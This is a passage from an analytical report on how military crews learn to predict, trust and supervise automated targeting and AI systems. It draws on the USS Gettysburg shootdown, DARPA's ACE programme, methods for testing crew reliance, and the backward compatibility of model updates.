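People ordered both shots. In 2003, Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile and a crew accepted the classification. The *Gettysburg*'s displays left the jets unidentified, and the crew itself concluded that they were hostile. That conclusion was more reasonable for a crew that believed its equipment was working.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 tracks approaching a ship are friendly and ten are hostile. If the IFF identifies 98 percent of the friendly aircraft, it leaves about two of them unidentified along with the ten hostile tracks, so an unidentified track is hostile about 85 percent of the time. If a fault makes the IFF miss half of the friendly aircraft, it leaves 45 of them unidentified, and only 18 percent of the unidentified tracks are hostile. These numbers are invented, but this kind of change is realistic. The screen looks the same in both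 cases, so an operator who hasn't heard about the fault can't tell which percentage applies.

That makes the change of watch an obvious time for a fixed procedure. The outgoing watch could report each identification system as working, unreliable or broken, and the incoming watch could repeat the report and state its consequence, for example "IFF unreliable, disregard missing replies". Training would then have to include exercises in which equipment fails just before a handover, or crews will soon treat the report as a formality.

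The group's method of command left little time to correct a mistake. Under "command by negation", a subordinate acts on the commander's general intent unless a superior countermands him. The cruiser is then like a weapon in automatic mode supervised by the group's staff, because its action goes ahead if they hesitate. Shukla argues that the method suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in the IFF and data links called for tighter control. A group could require the cruiser to get permission before firing near the carrier's landing route whenever its IFF is unreliable. But if the track were a real missile, the ship might be lost while waiting for an answer.

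#### Training, equipment and command

| Kind of failure | On the *Gettysburg* and in the strike group |
|---|---|
| Training | Two days of group exercise in place of ten; few days with the carrier; poor proficiency among watchstanders |
| Equipment | Repeated IFF and Link 16 faults; radar trouble on the aircraft overhead |
| Command | No part for the cruiser in planning the strike; unreported faults; an uninformed new watch; the captain's decision to fire; the late response from the group's staff |

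Investigators mostly blamed the captain. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had, and said his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. They also criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

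A working IFF would probably have marked the jets as friendly, which could have prevented the accident by itself. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy officer said the problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. Faulty equipment therefore does little to explain why this particular crew fired. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives.

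Investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not use forceful backup, although they had trained in it and were certified. The airline crews in the NTSB's review had the same problem. Teaching people to speak up seems to do little unless they also practise it with the officers they would have to contradict. For the *Gettysburg*'s crew, that practice would have meant exercises with the carrier's staff and air wing as well as drills within the ship.

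### Common training and the handler model

More time together would have helped the strike group, but armed forces can't keep every team together. Common training is therefore meant to make operators interchangeable. They all learn the same modes, orders and checks, so any of them can take over any copy of the machine.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a closer relationship modelled on soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't see how a dog reaches a decision, but learns from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that trust in an opaque AI system can also come more from familiarity than from transparency. Knowing the order a dog has been given isn't enough to predict how it will behave. Told to "fetch", a Labrador trained for hunting will bolt after the object, while one trained as a guide dog will take care not to endanger its owner.

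Under this model, the future handler joins while the system is still in training. The handler learns what data the system trains on, observes its mistakes and tries to trick or break it. After deployment, the handler decides whether it is safe and lawful to use the system for a given task, and is responsible for the result. When something goes wrong, the handler works with the technicians and has a say in any retraining.

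| | Common training | Handler model |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator learns | Modes, limits and orders that apply to every copy | How one system behaves, including how it failed in training |
| Basis of trust | Test results and rehearsed procedures | Long personal experience |
| When the operator leaves | Someone from another unit takes over | A replacement has to build up the same familiarity |
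| Main danger | Training turns into rote drills | The team depends on one person's instincts |

Trying to break the system is the most useful part of the proposal, because it produces the tough cases that Hawley wanted. The rest has weaker support. Wood argues for it without an experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, also expect people to predict a system better as they grow familiar with it, but they don't test this either. Familiarity can also do harm. Hawley reports that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent, and Barker and colleagues suspected the same of their long-standing tanker crews.

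The comparison with dogs also has limits, which Wood partly acknowledges. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, whereas a fault in an AI system may exist in every copy and spread across a network. Soldiers can also grow too attached to a machine whose purpose is to take risks for them. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software, which could move to another vehicle if the first were lost.

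That suggestion also makes part of the trust transferable. Identical copies of a program should behave alike in the same conditions, so a handler who knows one copy knows the others, at least until an update changes them. The handler's instincts are harder to pass on, because a replacement can't learn to sense that something is wrong just by reading a list of known failures. Wood himself says that a buyer can't expect full obedience from a dog that someone else has trained.

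A force could combine the two models by giving a few handlers early access to each new system and requiring them to write down what they learn. It would use their notes to set limits in the SOP and create cases for the simulator, and everyone else would train on those. Some of the handlers' intuition would be lost, but a unit could still function after they left.

### Swapping roles with the machine

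Members of human teams sometimes learn a colleague's job by doing it for a while. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, roboticists at MIT, tried this with a robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013). Their 36 participants prepared for a task in which a person placed screws and a robot drilled them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others prefer the robot to drill each one as they go.

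One group practised the task in a virtual environment, swapping roles with the robot between rounds. When the person took over the drilling, the robot could learn when that person wanted it done. People in the comparison group kept their own role and trained the robot by rating its actions as good or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real robot. In the teams that had swapped roles, the person and the robot spent 71 percent more time moving at once, and the person spent 41 percent less time waiting. These participants also reported more trust in the robot.

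The result supports practising with the machine rather than only correcting it. But the robot learned one person's preferences, so a replacement who liked a different order might find it harder to work with. The handler model has the same weakness, though here it lies in the machine. The task was also small and safe. The experiment did not measure whether people could catch the robot's mistakes, so their extra trust may not have matched the robot's reliability.

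For a weapon system, a swap in which only the person learns may be more useful. An instructor could give an operator only the measurements that the classifier receives, such as speed, height and heading, and ask for a label within a few seconds. An operator who labelled a returning fighter as a missile would see how little information the classifier had, and that it lacked the flight schedule. Crews could also swap roles with each other. A cruiser's watch officer who had spent a day planning flights with the air wing would have a better idea of what returning aircraft look like on the screen. These exercises are proposals, and their value in air defence still needs testing.

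### The US Air Force's experimental unit

The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, develops ideas for using uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, before ordinary squadrons receive them. In April 2026 the unit tested one of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command’s EOU Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A*, the Air Force described the testing as operator-driven experimentation "to inform tactics and procedures".

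*Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) describes a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, that was meant to develop operating procedures. The unit flew several sorties over a number of days and worked out how to service, refuel, arm and relaunch the drones. Airmen loaded dummy air-to-air missiles, and the drones flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. Much of this involved the ground crew, who also need a shared procedure to turn round an aircraft from another base.

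Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said the aim was to operate the drones outside a traditional test environment so that the unit could learn and make changes quickly. Official testers watched and collected data. The testers' commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions well ahead of the normal process, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. This approach involves operators early, much as Wood recommends, although the accounts don't mention them taking part in training the drones' software. The results may also be too favourable, because specialists who know the drones well will probably handle them better than an average squadron would.

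The Navy has rehearsed similar tactics in simulation. Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* describes F-35 pilots using touch-screen tablets to control several simulated wingmen against complex threats. Pilots can fly more sorties in the simulator in a week than they could on open-air ranges in a year, so they can practise many difficult cases. They will learn the right lessons only if the simulated drone behaves like the real one and makes the same mistakes.

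By November 2026, the Air Force's drones had flown in formation with one another and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). The Air Force has already ordered production batches and wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, so many of the pilots who fly with them will not have taken part in these early tests.

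The published accounts describe flights and ground work but give no detail on the tactics the unit has written or how it debriefs with fighter pilots. A useful debrief would cover what the pilot expected the drone to do as well as what it did, since a drone can complete its task and still surprise the pilots flying near it. A harder test will come when a squadron that has never flown with the drones uses the written tactics without the unit's help.

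## Testing whether the crew can predict the machine

Before a squadron relies on a drone in combat, it needs evidence that the drone and its written tactics work together, even if the drone has a good record on its own. A National Academies committee judged that people and AI will do better together than either would alone only if the people can predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

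The loss of the F-18 in 2003 shows why testers should measure these abilities separately. Patriot reported a false track, the tactical director did not foresee the effect of his order, and nobody overruled the system during the missile's flight. Testing only one of these steps would have missed the failures in the other two.

| Question | Test | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine perform? | Give it tracks whose true identity the testers know | Missed hostile tracks and false alarms, in each set of conditions |
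| Can the crew foresee what it will do? | Stop a simulation before the machine acts and ask | Correct predictions, for each kind of action |
| Does the crew rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | Mix wrong recommendations with right ones | Right and wrong acceptances, right and wrong overrides |

Performance is the easiest of the three to test, because engineers can run the software through thousands of simulated raids without a crew. They should still report results for heavy raids and quiet days separately. The other two tests take up crews' time, so they need more careful design.

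### Asking the crew what happens next

The prediction test needs a simulator that runs the same software as the real system. The tester pauses the simulation a moment before the machine would act, or at a point where the crew might wrongly expect it to act. Without conferring, each crew member writes down what the machine will do if nobody touches the controls, when, and which order would stop it. They get no more time than a real engagement would allow. The tester then resumes the simulation and compares the answers with what the machine does.

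The screens should stay on when the tester freezes the simulation, because a crew in action can look at them and the tester wants to know whether the screens give enough warning. Researchers who freeze simulations to measure pilots' awareness often blank the screens instead. Everyone whose words can cause a launch should take part, including an officer in a distant command post.

The table gives invented results for a tactical director over 40 stops.

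| What the machine did | Number of stops | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Held fire | 28 | 27 |
| Passed the decision to an operator | 6 | 5 |
| Fired | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **34** |

The director scored 85 percent overall, but writing "hold fire" every time would have scored 70 percent. He foresaw only two of the six launches, the actions that mattered most. Testers should therefore score each kind of action separately and include plenty of stops just before a launch, even if launches are rare in service.

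Testers should also compare crew members' answers with each other. *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat* (Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen, 2023) distinguishes accuracy from similarity in teams of F/A-18 pilots. A team's awareness is accurate if it matches the real world, and similar if the pilots' knowledge matches. Pilots with an inaccurate picture may have made the same mistake or different ones. Different mistakes may come out in conversation, but if the director and the operator both wrongly expect the battery to wait, a read-back between them may sound right to both.

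The test can also measure how much of the crew's knowledge is in the SOP. Suppose that operators with a year's experience on a system predict 90 percent of its actions, while newcomers who have learned only the SOP predict 60 percent. The 30-point difference comes from knowledge that the experienced operators have and the SOP lacks. Some of it may be a feel for the machine that nobody could write down, but the staff can start revising the SOP with the actions the newcomers failed to predict.

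An operator can correctly predict that the machine will make a mistake. Someone who writes "it will call that returning fighter a missile" knows enough to prevent the shot. The stops should therefore include errors that engineers have already found.

Designers can make some actions easier to predict by copying what trained people do. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the manoeuvre matched what they would have preferred to do, and on whether the system avoided acting unnecessarily.

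A learned system may find a good action that no pilot would have chosen. The War on the Rocks article on autonomous aircraft calls such behaviour "both correct and unexpected" and advises operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits rather than assume a malfunction. A pilot can make that judgement when a drone takes an odd route to a patrol point, but a crew with 20 seconds to veto a shot probably can't. The crew should therefore have to predict firing and stopping exactly in the test. Where the SOP leaves a choice to a learned component, they need only predict the limits of that choice.

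### Counting right and wrong reliance

A crew can predict a machine perfectly and still accept its mistakes. To measure reliance, testers mix wrong recommendations with right ones and sort the crew's decisions into four groups. In an invented example, a system recommends firing at 100 tracks, 80 of them hostile missiles and 20 friendly aircraft.

| Decision | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance (fires at a missile) | 79 | 66 |
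| Correct override (spares a friendly aircraft) | 6 | 19 |
| Wrong acceptance (fires at a friendly aircraft) | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong override (lets a missile through) | 1 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **85** | **85** |

Both crews are right 85 times, slightly better than the 80 they would have been right by always accepting the machine's judgement. But Crew A fires at 14 friendly aircraft, and Crew B lets 14 missiles through. Crew A needs practice at questioning the machine, while Crew B needs to learn when to rely on it.

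Their equal scores also depend on how often the machine is right. Crew A accepts 99 percent of right recommendations but overrules only 30 percent of wrong ones. Crew B accepts 83 percent of right recommendations and overrules 95 percent of wrong ones. If the crews kept these habits with a machine that was right 95 times in 100, Crew A would make about 95 correct decisions and Crew B about 83. With a machine that was right half the time, Crew A would make about 64 and Crew B about 89. A report should therefore give both rates for each crew, because an overall score applies only to the mix of right and wrong recommendations in that test.

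Under supervisory control, the crew accepts a recommendation by doing nothing, so an operator who isn't paying attention is scored as correct when the machine correctly fires at a missile. Testers can identify such an operator by checking responses to the wrong recommendations, or by asking the operator to predict what the machine will do with the same tracks.

With some systems, there is no clear moment when the user accepts the machine's advice. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again* describes an experiment with PathOptim, software that plans a pilot's route. When the tactical situation changed, the correct response was to refresh the plan, choose one of the routes and follow it. The researchers defined trust, undertrust and overtrust by the combination of steps each pilot took. They then replayed each mission with the eye-tracking data and radio calls to analyse every use of the software. This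 method is slow, but it can distinguish a pilot who checked a route and followed it from one who never looked at the alternatives.

### How much a clean record proves

Crew A overruled six of the 20 wrong recommendations, but with so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. Test reports often use a similar amount of evidence to make a stronger claim, that the system and its crew completed every exercise without a failure.

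Suppose that they complete n independent trials with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 exercises without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 10 percent. To support a claim that the rate is under 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they need about 475 and have to fix that number beforehand. Otherwise they could keep testing until the results looked good.

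A clean record is also limited evidence of reliability. A system that fails in one exercise out of 20 will get through 30 exercises without a failure about a fifth of the time.

#### Scripts and repeated trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the crew will face. Scripted exercises meet both assumptions poorly. If a unit runs five scripts six times each, the software may respond identically every time a script is repeated, and the crew knows what is coming after the first run. The 30 exercises may then provide little more evidence than five, for which the upper bound is 45 percent.

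Even 45 percent is reliable only if someone picked the five scripts at random from the situations the unit might meet. In practice, the writers choose situations they have thought of, usually ones for which the crew has a procedure. Hawley reports that Patriot's problems in later tests arose particularly when events departed from the script, which suggests that scripts chosen this way can miss many problems.

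Testers can't solve the problem by counting tracks instead of exercises, because the tracks in one exercise share the same weather, radar settings and crew. Ten exercises with 30 tracks each therefore provide fewer than 300 independent trials. A common rough correction divides the total number of tracks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tracks in each exercise and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, an invented value, the 300 tracks count as about 44 independent trials, which raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

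Exercises provide better evidence if an outsider draws the conditions at random and an opposing team chooses its own moves, but there will still be too few exercises to measure rare failures directly. A force can instead estimate the machine's error rate from simulations without a crew, then plant errors in crewed exercises to see how many the crew catches. If the machine misidentifies one track in 100 and the crew misses 70 percent of the errors, as Crew A did, about seven tracks in 1,000 will end in a wrong decision. This assumes real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. Crews who know that a test contains errors will probably look harder than they would on a quiet night, so the true figure may be higher. The estimate also applies only to the software version the crew used.

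### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

Counting how often people rely on a machine takes many trials, and the tester must know the right answers, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of whether people trust it. They give people questionnaires, watch how much they use the machine, or record signals such as heart rate and gaze. These methods often give different results.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared Army aviators' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen aviators each completed four five-minute trials on a computer, managing four tasks at once, including tracking a target and answering radio messages. They could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it.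 The automation was 70 percent accurate in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

Aviators who said beforehand that they tended to trust technology also reported more trust in this automation after using it. But neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it, and they used it about as much when it was 70 percent accurate as when it was 90 percent accurate. The task and their workload had more effect. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other two tasks, and they followed prompts more often when their workload was high. A battery's crew might likewise accept more recommendations when it has the least time to check them.

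With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and five minutes may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in accuracy. Their steady use of the automation was not necessarily a mistake, because overall they scored better the more they used it. The study measured how long the automation was on but did not assess whether each use was wise. Still, a commander would have learned very little from the questionnaires about which of these aviators would rely most on the automation.

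#### Where the measures agree

Other studies have found closer agreement between reported trust and behaviour. Hartzler led a 2023 experiment at the training company CAE in which people directed drones in a simulated search and rescue and rated their trust during the task. When their ratings were high, they more often behaved in ways that showed trust.

CAE then tried the same rating scale in an F-16 simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four drones against enemy air defences. Each of four missions contained five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each track was real, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. In two missions, the recommendations were all good or all bad.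 In the other two, the first three were good and the last two bad, or the reverse.

| Measure | How it compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Trust rating during the mission, from 1 to 5 | Averaged 3.8 when recommendations were good or began well, and 2.4 when they were bad or began badly |
| Trust questionnaire after the mission | Correlated with the rating during the mission (0.59), with following recommendations (0.48) and with identifying tracks correctly (0.41) |
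| Following recommendations | No significant correlation with the rating during the mission |
| Heart rate, pilots only | Differed very slightly around the moments when they learned whether a decision had been right |

The two kinds of self-report agreed fairly well with each other, but only the questionnaire was significantly related to what people did. This may be because participants filled it in after the system had told them whether each decision was right, which combat crews often don't find out. A bad mission could therefore have lowered both participants' scores and their opinion of the drones.

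Scielzo and Lin conclude that early recommendations anchored people's trust, because trust did not change significantly when the recommendations' accuracy changed later in a mission. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each mixed mission had three early recommendations and only two later ones, so an average over the whole mission would favour the early ones even if people adjusted promptly. Testers could settle this by comparing ratings from just before and just after the change. CAE also paid for the study and developed the rating scale, so an independent test would be useful.

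#### What a heartbeat can show

The heart-rate result is the least informative. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and the researchers lost much of their data. They also centred the heart-rate windows on news of success or failure, which could affect a pilot's heart rate whether or not he trusted the drones.

Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures of trust out of their study for a similar reason. They argue the usual signals measure arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A supervisor's pulse might rise because he doubts the machine, because he believes its warning of an incoming missile, or because he is flying a tight turn. Gaze is easier to interpret, since an operator who never looks at the machine's display can't be checking it. But frequent looks can mean either distrust or the careful monitoring the SOP requires.

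Even an accurate measure of trust does not show whether the trust is justified. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one to attack a target on the ground. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust in the others. The same trust ratings for the other three would be sensible if the unreliable drone had a broken sensor, but too high if it had a fault in software that all four shared.

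### Trust flights in Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019, moved trust measurement into real aircraft. Its test problem was dogfighting, which is close combat between fighters. DARPA's *ACE*, a summary of the programme, lists its aims as measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting people's trust in combat autonomy. In the programme's model of teamwork, the AI flies the dogfight while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. The pilot needs to check the AI often enough to notice a dangerous manoeuvre without neglecting the wider battle.

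The programme moved quickly from simulation to flight. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, software from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over California with a safety pilot aboard to take control if necessary. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the flights had no major problems but that some results differed from those in simulation. Such differences limit how far testers can rely on simulator trials, even after hundreds without a fault.

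The work on trust mostly used other aircraft. Air Force test pilots flew many flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, while sensors in the cockpit recorded their physiological responses. DARPA says these responses gave researchers "clues" as to whether a pilot trusted the AI. According to Scielzo and Lin, the programme also used eye tracking and data on how pilots interacted with the AI's controls. In January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School held another trust event in simulators, and DARPA planned flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate pilots' trust.

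An experiment partly funded by ACE measured pilots' attention and tried to improve it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had pilots carry out combat tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, workload, trust and task performance. A system designed to help pilots divide their attention improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced their workload.

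These are promising results from real flight, where mistakes and physical strain matter more than at a desk. But the agent's control was only simulated, so the experiment gives more direct evidence of how pilots divide their attention than of how they respond to an AI's mistakes. Higher trust would be an improvement only if pilots still intervened when they needed to. To establish that, testers would have to introduce errors at a safe altitude and count how many the pilots caught with and without the attention system.

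Squadrons also face conditions that test pilots don't. MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) noted in *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem* that ACE and similar projects had run only in isolated or developmental settings. Test pilots spend their careers looking for faults in aircraft, so they may well monitor an AI more closely than an ordinary pilot would on the tenth routine sortie of a month.

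### Reliability or fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is the wrong test for AI systems that propose plans or predict what an enemy will do, because testers usually can't find out whether a plan was the best one available. A plan can fail even though every alternative was worse, or succeed for reasons that had nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a test for systems that classify objects, because people can check the answers, such as whether a track was a missile, and retrain the systems. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer, and "mysteries", which don't.

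Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that an AI system can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Pfaff would judge the people, software and procedures together by how well they fit their environment, and repeat the assessment in every decision cycle. He divides fit into three parts. The tests in the table are suggested ways to measure those parts and do not come from Pfaff.

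| Part of fit | What Pfaff means by it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The system finds the relevant information and presents it clearly, at an acceptable cost in effort | Hide ten important facts in the incoming reports and count how many the staff knows an hour later |
| Inference | People and machine together produce plausible explanations that suit the context | Ask for two explanations of the enemy's movements and the evidence that would separate them |
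| Adaptation | Decisions come in time, and feedback changes the staff's understanding | Destroy a bridge halfway through the exercise and time how long the staff takes to revise the plan |

The argument is strongest on what to test, because a planning system that scores well alone may still mislead a staff that can't question it, just as a crew may accept every mistake a good classifier makes. Pfaff is also right that one battle can't validate a plan, but he gives up on measuring reliability too early. If a system gives a 70 percent chance that the enemy will use the northern road, a single outcome proves almost nothing. Over 100 such forecasts, about 70 should come true, and if only 50 do, the system is overconfident. This record would become less useful when the enemy changed tactics, but so would a missile classifier's. Many parts of a plan also have right answers, such as whether the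 trucks have enough fuel to reach the river.

The claim that unreliable systems are safer needs better evidence. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, people trusted poor recommendations less and followed them less often, but they also identified fewer tracks correctly. In a study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators used automation about as much when it was less accurate. Unreliability may make people more alert in some settings, but it did not protect them from the machine's errors in either study.

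Pfaff compares a commander's trust in such a system to an animal's trust in its senses, and observes that a predator needs to catch only enough prey to survive. Being right often enough is an adequate standard for a plan that a staff can revise the next day, but not for permission to fire, where one error can kill a pilot. If a planning system sends its output straight to weapons crews, its errors need to be counted as strictly as those in any other recommendation to fire.

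His commentary also sets no minimum standard for fit, so a staff could claim a good fit after any success. Evaluators would do better to set one before the exercise, such as producing a revised plan within 20 minutes of losing the bridge. They could then give the same problem to a comparable staff without the software, since a system that fits well should at least help its users do better than that staff.

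## Changing the machine after the crew has learned it

Test results and a crew's experience both apply to one version of a machine. An operator who has worked with a classifier for a year knows roughly where it goes wrong, and much of the operator's value as a supervisor comes from that knowledge. A new version may make fewer mistakes in total but make some in cases the operator has stopped checking.

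Suppose a crew meets 100 equally common situations. The old version of its system gets 10 of them wrong, and the crew knows all 10 and corrects the machine every time. The new version gets only six wrong, but four of those are situations that the old version got right. The crew has heard that the update is an improvement, so it keeps trusting the machine in those four situations and checking it in the original 10. The last column shows a more conservative update that fixes fewer of the old failures but adds none.

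| | Old version | New version | Conservative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations the machine gets wrong | 10 | 6 (2 old, 4 new) | 8 (all old) |
| Machine accuracy | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Old successes kept | (baseline) | 86 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The new version is the most accurate of the three, but it is the only one that leads to wrong decisions. The crew also keeps checking eight situations that no longer need it. If a check means asking another battery, the extra checks only waste time. But if the crew has learned to reverse the machine's answer in the 10 bad situations, it will turn eight right answers into wrong ones and make 12 errors in all.

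Good crews lose the most from such an update. A crew that caught only half of the old failures would make five errors both before and after it. Crew A, which overruled just 30 percent of wrong recommendations in the earlier test of reliance, would improve slightly, from seven errors to between five and six, because it had little knowledge to lose.

Crews can relearn from experience, but slowly. Each new type of failure occurs once in 100 tracks on average, so a crew needs about 300 tracks for a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular type, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Even then, the crew learns from the failure only if it finds out that the machine was wrong.

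### Measuring compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrow a term from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. A compatible update to a classifier makes no mistakes in situations that the old version handled correctly. Few updates meet that standard completely, so Bansal and colleagues score them by the share of old successes that survive:

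compatibility = (situations both versions get right) ÷ (situations the old version gets right)

The new version in the example scores 86/90, or about 96 percent, and the conservative update scores 100 percent.

Bansal and colleagues also define a looser, local compatibility, which counts only the situations where a particular user trusts the machine. If a crew always checks the machine's labels for helicopters, it loses little when an update makes those labels worse. A force with hundreds of crews can't keep track of when each one trusts the machine, so it will usually have to aim for the stricter standard.

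A single score can hide a serious loss because every error counts the same. The four new failures might all involve decoys labelled as missiles, or they might all involve friendly aircraft. Testers should report separate scores for hostile and friendly tracks, and list the new failures.

### What incompatible updates did to teams

To find out how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game. Each worker inspected 150 box-like objects for defects with an AI assistant called Marvin. The worker could accept Marvin's label or press "compute" to get the correct answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. The researchers set the true labels at random, so workers could not learn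 to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

Marvin failed whenever an object had a certain pair of visible features, such as being both blue and square. After 75 objects, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85 percent of the time, with a different failure pattern for each group.

| Group | Marvin's failures after the update |
|---|---|
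| Same | The same two features as before |
| Compatible | Three features that cover only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares |
| Incompatible | Three features that include objects Marvin used to get right |

Compatible updates improved the teams' scores. The incompatible update gave workers a more accurate assistant, but they scored lower than they would have with the old version because they had to learn again when it would fail. Their scores dipped after the change and then settled.

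Under the game's payments, an incompatible update could also take a long time to pay for itself. In the example of 100 situations, a crew that knew the old version perfectly would earn 360 cents per 100 tracks. Just after the update it would earn 280, because four wrong acceptances would cost 64 cents and the crew would lose the 16 cents it used to earn in those situations. Once it had fully relearned the machine, it would earn 376. The crew therefore loses 80 cents per 100 tracks while relearning and gains 16 afterwards, so it must use the new version after that for five times as long as the relearning took to break even. If another incompatible update arrives before then, the crew will be worse off than if it had kept the old version.

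Military crews have more training than these workers, but they rarely find out within seconds whether a decision was right. In Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator, military operators' trust did not change significantly when the drones' accuracy changed during a mission. The study can't show how quickly pilots adjust, but it gives no reason to expect them to notice a new fault promptly.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

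A new version of a model isn't automatically compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. They repeated this 500 times for each of three prediction tasks, using both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network. The new versions predicted better in every case, but they made mistakes on many examples that the old versions had got right.

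| Prediction | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 72% | 53% |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 66% | 63% |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 40% | 76% |

In the worst case, the new version made mistakes on 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so a routine release might introduce fewer of these errors.

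The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose changes what the training process penalises. Ordinary training minimises a loss, L, which measures how far the classifier's answers are from the correct ones and ignores the old version. They add a second term:

new loss = L + λD

D is the same loss, counted only over the examples that the old version got right. The developer chooses λ. Training is ordinary when λ is 0, and when λ is 1 those examples count double, which puts more weight on keeping them right. In the experiments with logistic regression, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, but this also copied its mistakes.

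This method can protect performance only on the kinds of cases in the data. If a crew often sees fighters returning to a carrier and the developer's examples contain none, an update could make the system worse at recognising them without changing the compatibility score. The crew's own recorded tracks would make better test data, and a unit could ask for every test to include its hardest recorded cases.

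### How much warning the crew gets

Many learned policies never change after delivery, and a crew can get to know them as it would any other machine. The others can change in three ways.

| Kind of change | Warning | Whether two units still have the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic update, released every few months | Days or weeks, with time for training | Yes, once both have installed it |
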